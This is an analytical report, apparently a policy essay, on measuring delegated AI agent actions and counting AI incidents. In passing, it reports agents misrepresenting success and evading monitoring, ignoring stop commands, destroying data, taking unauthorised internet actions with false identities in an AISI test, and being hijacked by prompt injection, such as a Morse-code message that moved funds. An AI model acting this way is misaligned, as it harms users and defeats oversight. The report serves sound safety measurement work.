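The last column multiplies the other four. It shows what the firm would lose if every action were wrong and only checks and reversals protected it. Payments are 0.5% of the actions but two thirds of the weighted total. Doubling file edits would almost double the plain count and raise the weighted total by 5%, while doubling payments would barely change the plain count and raise the weighted total by two thirds.

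The weights depend on judgement, so a firm could choose ones that lower its total. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that people check reversible and irreversible actions equally often, which may be badly wrong.

### What developers download

Stein collected 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, from 19,388 public servers. These servers are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools, and they all use the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the tools into those for perceiving, reasoning and acting. Fourteen people then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time, which is good enough for a broad trend despite the disagreements.

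Over those 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove much of the shift towards action.

*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the rise to 65% as a change in the tools that agents use, but Stein's data measure downloads, an imperfect proxy for use. A server that a developer installs once and runs 10,000 times counts as one download, while a server that an automated test reinstalls every day counts as 30 downloads a month. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download records, and those records omit the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the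 data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

He also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers nine tools that act and one that reads, installing it for an agent that only reads still adds nine uses to the action count. Part of the rise could therefore reflect the popularity of servers that bundle many action tools. The upward trend is believable, but 65% is not the share of agents' calls that change something.

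Stein judged stakes by matching each tool to an occupation and using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Rating whole occupations is crude, since medical tools are rated as high-stakes even though they typically process images and do not authorise prescriptions.

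A browser tool has the same label whether it is used to read a newspaper or file a tax return. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, and to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them. By February 2026, 62% of new servers already showed signs that an AI system had helped write them.

### A calendar tool four months early

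Public tools can appear well before ordinary users get the same ability. Stein's example is an unofficial Google Calendar tool that a developer published on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot, Claude, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Someone watching the public servers would have had four to eight months' notice.

That lead time is useful to a regulator, and Stein tried the method on payments in a project with Britain's financial authorities. But the calendar tool was an early sign of wider adoption, not of harm. It is also a single case picked in hindsight. Many of the other tools will never be widely used, and nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without knowing how many. The method also gives no early sign of a new ability that a provider launches first in its own product.

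### Almost a million tool calls

AI providers can directly observe the tool calls that agents make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 calls that customers' software made through its public API, which lets other companies build on Claude. Claude read each call in context and labelled it. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

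These figures are more direct than downloads, but they cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic also can't tell whether a call had real effects. A trade may be a simulation, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security tests. The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible to Claude, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported a person when there was none. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

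Labelling errors matter most for rare categories. Suppose the model recognised 80% of truly irreversible calls but also mislabelled 0.5% of reversible ones. It would report 0.8% of calls as irreversible when the true share was just under 0.4%, and most of the calls with that label would be reversible. It would also miss a fifth of the truly irreversible calls. Anthropic checked its labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading customers' calls.

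The 0.8% also depends on what else agents are doing. If customers made another million calls to edit files, the irreversible share would halve even though the number of irreversible calls stayed the same. Coding agents weigh heavily in the sample because one programming task can take hundreds of calls, while a customer email takes one.

Finally, each label covers only one call. An agent might read a customer list, copy it into a file and upload the file to a public website. It may have permission for each step, and may upload other files every day, but together the steps leak private data. A count of single calls can miss this, as can a reviewer who sees only the latest request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which 80 volunteers approved or refused agents' requests. Some saw earlier events as a plain log, while others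 saw the same facts arranged to show what the actions would add up to.

### How many irreversible calls had nobody involved?

The most worrying calls are irreversible ones with no person involved, and the two headline percentages don't reveal how many there are. In a million calls, 0.8% is 8,000 irreversible calls, and 27%, or 270,000, have no apparent human involvement. If involvement were independent of reversibility, the overlap would be

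8,000 × 0.27 = 2,160

There is no good reason to assume independence, though. All three rows below fit the published percentages exactly:

| What people do | Irreversible, person involved | Irreversible, nobody involved | Reversible, nobody involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in every irreversible call | 8,000 | 0 | 270,000 |
| Take part regardless of reversibility | 5,840 | 2,160 | 267,840 |
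| Take part in no irreversible call | 0 | 8,000 | 262,000 |

The true figure could be anything from 0 to 8,000. The students' insistence on confirming emails suggests that it is below 2,160. But some agents are designed to act unattended. In Anthropic's data, a group of calls in which agents automatically sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy. Complex work also gets less supervision. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, such as editing a line of code.

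Only a joint count of calls that are both irreversible and have nobody involved can settle the question. Anthropic labelled the same calls for both properties, so it could presumably publish one. Breaking that count down by stakes would make it more useful, because 2,160 unsupervised reminders matter much less than the same number of unsupervised payments.

### Longer runs and changing supervision

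Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the duration that only one run in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from the middle of that month.

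The dip could have happened without anyone becoming more cautious. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Suppose 2 in 1,000 of existing users' runs last over 40 minutes and none of the newcomers' do. Once newcomers make up half of all runs, the share drops to 1 in 1,000 even if nobody changes their behaviour. Duration is also an awkward measure because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

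As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it act without approval more often and also interrupt it more. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of runs to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

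That is plausible for programming, where people can test the result. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they become experienced. Anthropic expects the pattern to develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, including file reads. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures exclude sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of the total and probably the least supervised.

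### What is human involvement worth?

A person can be involved without exercising much control. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and over time many stopped paying close attention to them. Most requests may be sensible, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But with a rate this high, a count of approvals can't distinguish users who review carefully from those who always click yes.

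A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical problem with a coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts, all of whom would count as humans in the loop, chose that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, their choices would have matched the assigned option only by chance.

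Some control also happens before an agent makes any call, through limits on which tools it can use. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that the most common arrangement, in 40% of cases, was a log and a list of permitted tools, with no approval step. Someone who limits an agent to three harmless tools may be safer than someone who approves every request, but would score zero on a count of approvals.

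The count of delegated actions also depends on the default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, software would check most commands instead of the user in new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic reports that in its tests this caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Human approvals will have fallen sharply after that date whether or not users trust the agent more, and the agent may even have become safer.

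### Counting more than one company's calls

Comparable figures from other providers are scarce. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, in which tool use reached about 15% of all text processed by late 2025. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of organisations running agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. Neither figure separates reversible actions from irreversible ones.

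In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish measures of how well they oversee their own agents. 杨 reports the first figures in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. In August, about 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at once, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than 1 billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. 杨 points out that this is not a rate of errors or dangerous behaviour. It would rise if the agents got worse or if the monitor got stricter.

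Most organisations would struggle even to count the actions they delegate to AI. Srikumar and Nguyen explain that a bank that recorded every call and every step of its agents' reasoning would face impractical costs, and that the records are scattered among companies that don't share them. They propose a common format for records and closer monitoring where the stakes are higher.

The arithmetic supports their second proposal. Computer security teams often save money by recording only a sample, such as one data packet in 1,000. Sampling the million calls above at that rate would capture about eight irreversible ones, too few to estimate how many irreversible calls had nobody involved. Keeping every irreversible call and one in 1,000 of the rest would take about 9,000 records, less than 1% of the total, provided that the software can recognise an irreversible call when it happens.

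### Do these counts warn of harm?

No published study appears to have tested delegated-action counts against later incidents. Stein says he does not measure risk directly, and neither of Anthropic's studies of agent use compares its figures with later harm. These counts therefore have no known hit rate, false alarm rate or AUROC.

The argument for tracking delegated actions is that AI agents can cause harm through them. An agent that cannot make payments cannot pay a fraudster, and Stein attributes cases where agents deleted live databases or exposed patient records to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. But as with antibiotic doses, we can know that delegated actions can cause harm without knowing how much harm a given number of them will cause.

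Counts also arrive too late to warn of sudden harm, which can follow a delegated action within seconds. Anthropic published its data for April 2026 in mid-June. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it, and no monthly count could have warned of that. A single bad action also barely changes a large total. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, with minimal effect. Counts could at best warn of a slower change, in which organisations give agents more authority each month until a common fault would do serious damage.

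Researchers could begin by testing shorter links, as Mazri suggests for industrial plants. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%, and of agents evading monitoring in about another 2%. Roughly 170 sessions of each kind are enough to check whether agents misbehave more often per action when people approve fewer of their actions. This would only test for misbehaviour, most of which may do no lasting damage.

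### Delegation as well-placed trust

People may be delegating more simply because they have noticed that the systems have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the later study, people with expert knowledge of a task got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with about five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. If errors per action fall faster than the number of actions grows, total harm falls even as the count rises.

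This reading is at least as plausible as the alarming one, but the evidence for it is limited. Claude used signs such as passing tests to judge whether the sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterwards. An agent can also complete its task and do damage along the way. Experts may get better results because they know what to ask for, in which case their success doesn't show that a novice could safely delegate as much.

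The change of default in August 2026 reduced human approval on a known date, for a reason unrelated to any individual user's trust. If Anthropic compared harmful errors per action just before and just after that date, it could estimate how much human approval had reduced those errors, at least for programmers and compared with this particular replacement.

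## What does counting AI incidents show?

Incident counts show that AI systems already cause harm, and a single report can reveal a cause that nobody had predicted. Recorded totals are rising fast, but this doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because more use and more reporting would also raise them.

### Two ways of collecting incidents

People choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, while software chooses those in the OECD's monitor.

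The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms", so near misses and deaths both get incident numbers. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes starting work on the database in 2018 to give AI companies a shared record of past failures, which airlines already had. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what counts as an incident. Each incident needs at least one supporting report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a collection of more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports.

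The OECD's monitor uses a commercial service that groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events (clusters of articles about the same occurrence). One language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. The process starts with about 1,000 AI events a day. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards it identifies, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day.

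By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, but far fewer were cases of AI harming someone. Of 17 entries dated 1 and 2 December, nine were hazards. Only one of these was a near miss in the ordinary sense, a cyberattack on Greek ministries that defenders stopped before it did damage. Seven were warnings or advice, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and a forecast of a worldwide collapse in asset prices.

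The other eight entries were incidents, but three were lawsuits in which the harm was still only alleged. Another concerned a 2025 settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

### The counts so far

Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which takes its figures from Stanford University's AI Index. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

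More recent figures come from the numbers that editors assign to new entries. Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup* lists the entries added from August to October 2025. The next roundup and those for February to April 2026 and May to July continue the series. The last row below uses the highest entry number on the database's front page in mid-November.

| Period | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
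| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The pace of new entries rose by more than three quarters in a year, but this counts entries by the date editors added them, not the date of the event. Of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch, only about a third describe events from those three months. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

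Late additions also change the totals for earlier years. More than 35 entries in the May to July batch describe events from 2025, which would add about a tenth to that year's total of 362. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that past years' figures keep changing as entries are added, so the latest period tends to look better than it was. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that reporting delays can likewise create a false impression that cyber incidents are becoming rarer.

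A total also mixes very different harms. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's entries. It reports that around half the entries involve systems that generate images, voices or video, and that the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. In the May to July batch, 27 entries concern scams and impersonation, 25 concern political influence, and 11 concern AI agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. The total could double because of fake celebrity endorsements while agents with access to bank accounts became safer, or it could fall while those agents became more dangerous.

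### Why a count can rise

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If the number of uses and the share of harms recorded each grew by 25%, the count would rise by 56% even though each use was as safe as before. That is almost exactly the 55% increase from 2024 to 2025. If use had instead tripled and the recorded share had stayed the same, a 55% increase would mean that harm per use had roughly halved.

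Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that these explanations call for radically different policies and that a count alone cannot distinguish them. If systems are failing more often, their developers need to fix them, whereas a rise caused by better detection reflects an improvement.

The share of incidents that gets recorded can also fall. Journalists prefer stories that are new or moving, so once a harm such as voice-cloning scams becomes routine, they may stop covering it. Databases built on news reports would then miss new cases even as the harm continues to grow.

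### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's monitor offers one correction, dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI events in the news. By early 2026 the count had risen while this share stayed roughly stable, and by December the OECD said the share had gone down.

This is evidence against the claim that harm makes up a growing share of AI news. Using a share also avoids mistaking more coverage for more harm, since a raw count rises when newspapers write more about AI. But the denominator measures news coverage, not use. Suppose 300 of 30,000 AI events in a month are incidents or hazards, a share of 1%. A year later, stock-market flotations and product launches have doubled AI news to 60,000 events a month, and incidents and hazards have risen to 450. The share has fallen to 0.75%, whether AI use has grown by 10% or tenfold.

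The numerator has a similar problem because it includes warnings. The share can rise in a month when many famous people predict disaster, even if no additional people are harmed.

### One set of harms, three rates

A better denominator would count the opportunities for harm. For driverless cars, that would be miles driven, but most uses of AI have no obvious equivalent. Santoro points out that almost all the largest American companies use software to screen job applicants, yet nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

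His hardest case is health care, where he considers three denominators. One is every output that an AI system produces, including risk scores that no doctor ever looks at. Another is every decision in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is every patient encounter in which an AI system is active at all. Here are two invented hospitals with the same number of harmful events:

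| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 6 | 6 |
| AI outputs | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm per 100,000 outputs | 3 | 6 |
| Harm per 1,000 decisions | 2 | 3 |
| Harm per 1,000 encounters | 6 | 3 |

Hospital A looks safer per output and per decision, while hospital B looks safer per encounter. Hospital A could also halve its rate per output by installing a second system that produces 200,000 more scores that no one reads.

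Decisions seem the best of the three, because they are where AI can change what happens to a patient. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a diagnosis. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their electronic records marked them, which most don't yet do. Even then, the rate would not show that AI had caused the harm, since some patients would also have been harmed under an unaided doctor. Showing that would require comparing these patients with similar ones treated without AI.

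### Screenshots of misbehaving agents

News reports are a poor source for small technical failures, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for these in posts on X instead. The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, were searching for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share.

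The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting a problem, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model kept the 183,420 posts that might show something relevant. The paper's summary describes all of these posts as transcripts, but the researchers designed the filter to let doubtful cases through. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of each remaining post's evidence from 0 to 9. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored at least 5.

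Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Part of that rise could come from people posting more, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two other trends. Posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing any negative reaction to AI grew by a factor of 1.3. Incidents per filtered post nearly tripled, so a general increase in complaints is unlikely to explain the rise.

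The study makes no such correction for growth in the use of agents, which is a serious gap. Several new agentic models came out during those five months, along with OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents. Downloads of tools for agents had also been growing very quickly. If people ran three times as many agents at the end of the study as at the beginning, the remaining rise could have happened with no change in how often an agent misbehaves. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also note that users may have become better at posting good evidence.

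The standard of evidence was moderate. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that looked more like misbehaviour than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. Either disobedience or concealment was enough for an incident to count, even if it wasn't scheming in the full sense.

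To check Claude's scoring, two people rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is respectable, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a small false alarm rate. If Claude had wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more would have been mistakes. Such errors would inflate the count more than the trend, because their number should have grown only as fast as the number of filtered posts.

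So the study is good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but weak evidence of how common it is. The cases include an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after several commands to stop, and one that destroyed an online system holding two and a half years of students' work. Most of the harm was minor or reversible. In the more severe cases, incompetence often explains the damage at least as well as any hidden goal. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that a rising rate of disobedience could warn of worse incidents, as near misses do in aviation, but nobody has yet tested whether it does.

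### A precursor found during testing

Some of the most informative events happen before a product reaches the public. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one from July 2026, when AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

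This is a precursor in the same sense as a gas leak that does not ignite. Several safeguards had failed or were missing, and the only one left was one person's suspicion. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases.

The event is also hard to count. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, but most belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. A database could reasonably record one incident, 10 or 19. The rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, is also not an estimate of how often agents behave this way elsewhere, because AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. In a similar episode in October, agents run by a different testing firm attacked the website of the research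 organisation Epoch AI, and the AI Incident Database gave that episode its own incident number.

### What the law requires companies to report

Public databases depend on somebody deciding to publish. AI companies often know the most about their own failures, but McGregor argues that they have a strong reason not to write them down, because a frank account could become evidence in a lawsuit. Reporting laws are meant to overcome that reluctance.

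| Rules | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | Applicable since August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Mostly postponed to December 2027 or later |

According to The Paypers, the two American deadlines apply to critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. The EU's deadlines depend on the harm. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and normally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For general-purpose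 models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a five-day limit for serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but its duty to report will have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems and set their providers' obligations also apply. Amendments published in July delayed those rules until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Some writers have nonetheless treated Article 73 as fully in operation because of its starting date. The final guidance on the article was also still missing in July. The same amendments give the EU's AI Office a larger role, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will receive incident reports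 directly from the providers that it alone supervises.

None of these laws seems to have produced public figures so far. New York's has not started, and California's requires yearly anonymised summaries only from 2027. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such reports on a large scale did not yet exist. The laws also cover only the most serious cases, so they will miss most of the small failures that happen often enough to calculate a rate from.

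The first years of figures will be hard to interpret. New York's total will rise from zero in 2027 even if companies have no more accidents than in 2026. After that, a legal duty to report should keep the share of accidents that gets recorded steadier than news coverage does, provided that companies comply and the definitions stay the same.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. A report that follows a death can give early warning only of harm to other people. Where a fault is spreading between systems, even two days may be too long to wait for a report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response could need information within hours or minutes.

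### A million actions without a disaster

What if the count of disasters is zero? By the rule of three, a million independent actions without a disaster are still compatible with a risk of up to 3 per million. That sounds small, but at a billion actions a day it would allow

1,000,000,000 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 3,000 disasters a day

A million actions is also a very short record. The agents working inside Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or a million about every 45 minutes. At a billion actions a day, the agents would need to complete about 1.1 trillion actions without a disaster, which would take three years, to bring the upper limit down to one disaster a year.

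The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded any disaster. If the chance of that were only even, the same clean record would allow a risk of 6 per million. The assumption is safe for a plane crash but may not be for an agent that quietly leaks a company's files. The screenshots on X suggest that much of what goes wrong is never recorded in a database, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database.

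The figure of 3,000 disasters a day is an upper limit. Other evidence, such as the small share of actions that are irreversible, suggests that the true risk is far lower.

### What one incident can reveal

The best argument for collecting incidents is that they can expose causes nobody thought to measure, which is useful even if the incidents are never counted. A count of deployments or delegated actions covers only what its designers thought to include. In May 2026, according to an entry in Atherton's roundup, someone used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. A regulator counting payment tools would have known that the bot could move money, but not that a Morse code message could make it do so. In another case from the same month, a document filed with a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI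 system.

Some failures are failures to act, which a count of AI systems' actions would miss. For example, the database includes the failure of Google's phone alert system during a 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The system underestimated the earthquake's strength, so millions of people received no urgent warning.

One well-described case can be enough to justify a change. After its own incident, AISI began limiting internet access more tightly in its exercises and introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It did not need to know whether such behaviour occurs in 8% of runs or 0.8%. McGregor credits learning from each failure in this way with much of aviation's safety record, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries on how to organise such learning for AI.

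Knowing the cause does not guarantee that people will act on it. Lawyers have been getting into trouble since 2023 for filing documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. Atherton's batch for May to July 2026 still has 19 entries for fabricated citations and similar failures in formal records, many of them in court papers. Even without a denominator, these entries show that publicity alone has not stopped such failures.

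## How can AI counts be combined, and what should each trigger?

Dividing the amount of harm by the amount of AI use shows whether each use is becoming safer, which neither count shows alone. This rate depends on rough estimates, though, and often can't be calculated for attacks by people. Since every signal is doubtful, it makes sense to start with easy precautions when the evidence is weak and add burdensome ones only when it is strong.

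### Separating harm from use

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use public data to separate growth in AI use from changes in harm per use.

An analyst starts with a monitoring question, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and what period it covers. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct record, such as the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the method gives no estimate.

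Comparing the two periods puts the question into one of four categories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too weak to show either direction, the question is "Unclassifiable".

Trends are more robust than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database records one case in 50 in both years, its growth rate is still correct, but the growth rate is wrong if the recorded share changes.

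### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

No public record answers this. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, so the researchers built estimates from other figures. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all American chatbot users. They estimated the number of users from ChatGPT's worldwide total, the American share of it (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. For December 2025, this gives

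243 million weekly users × 0.15% ≈ 364,000 conversations a week

OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesired responses. From those tests, the researchers estimated that the share of undesired responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
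| Undesired share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Use rose and harm per use fell, so the category is "Mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more undesired responses than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the category does not show the scale of harm and that people should always read it alongside the estimates.

Yearly totals also don't show how the count changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, undesired responses peaked at roughly 140,000 a week in July and fell below 30,000 by December, less than the 2024 average of about 46,000. A regulator who acted in early 2026 because of the yearly increase would have been responding to a problem that had already shrunk.

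That conclusion depends on whether other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, which had about 60% of the traffic by the end of 2025. If the others still gave undesired responses 60% of the time, the undesired share across all chatbots in December was about 29%, or about 105,000 responses a week. The share for the whole year would still have fallen, but only to about 44%.

Other assumptions are also weak. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so the undesired share in ordinary ones may be lower. There were no test results for the models in use in early 2024. Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. Most of the well-known suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps designed to agree with them, so their risk could be growing even if the average risk across all users falls.

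### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. They judged that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations within roughly those margins.

The harm rate falls in about 82% of such combinations and rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference, 68%, as classifiable and divides it in the ratio 82 to 14, which gives about 58% for "Mitigating" and 10% for "Escalating". The published weight for "Mitigating" is therefore a deliberately cautious score, well below the simulated chance of about 82% that the rate fell.

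The simulation also assumes that errors in harm and exposure are independent, but here they aren't, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the error would largely cancel out of the rate. Any conclusion about whether the rate fell therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests.

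The result for driverless cars is firmer because the crash count comes from mandatory reports. Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. "Mitigating" gets a weight of 91%.

### Why attacks by people are hard to classify

Attempted cyberattacks are harder to count than driverless cars' mileage because attackers do not announce them and many failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in who contributed data.

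Even a reliable count of breaches would not show whether defences are improving, because nobody knows even roughly how many attempts attackers make. If they made 10,000 attempts in the first year and 20,000 in the second, their success rate fell from 9.3% to 6.5%, and defences were improving. If they made 11,000 in the second year instead, their success rate rose to 11.8%.

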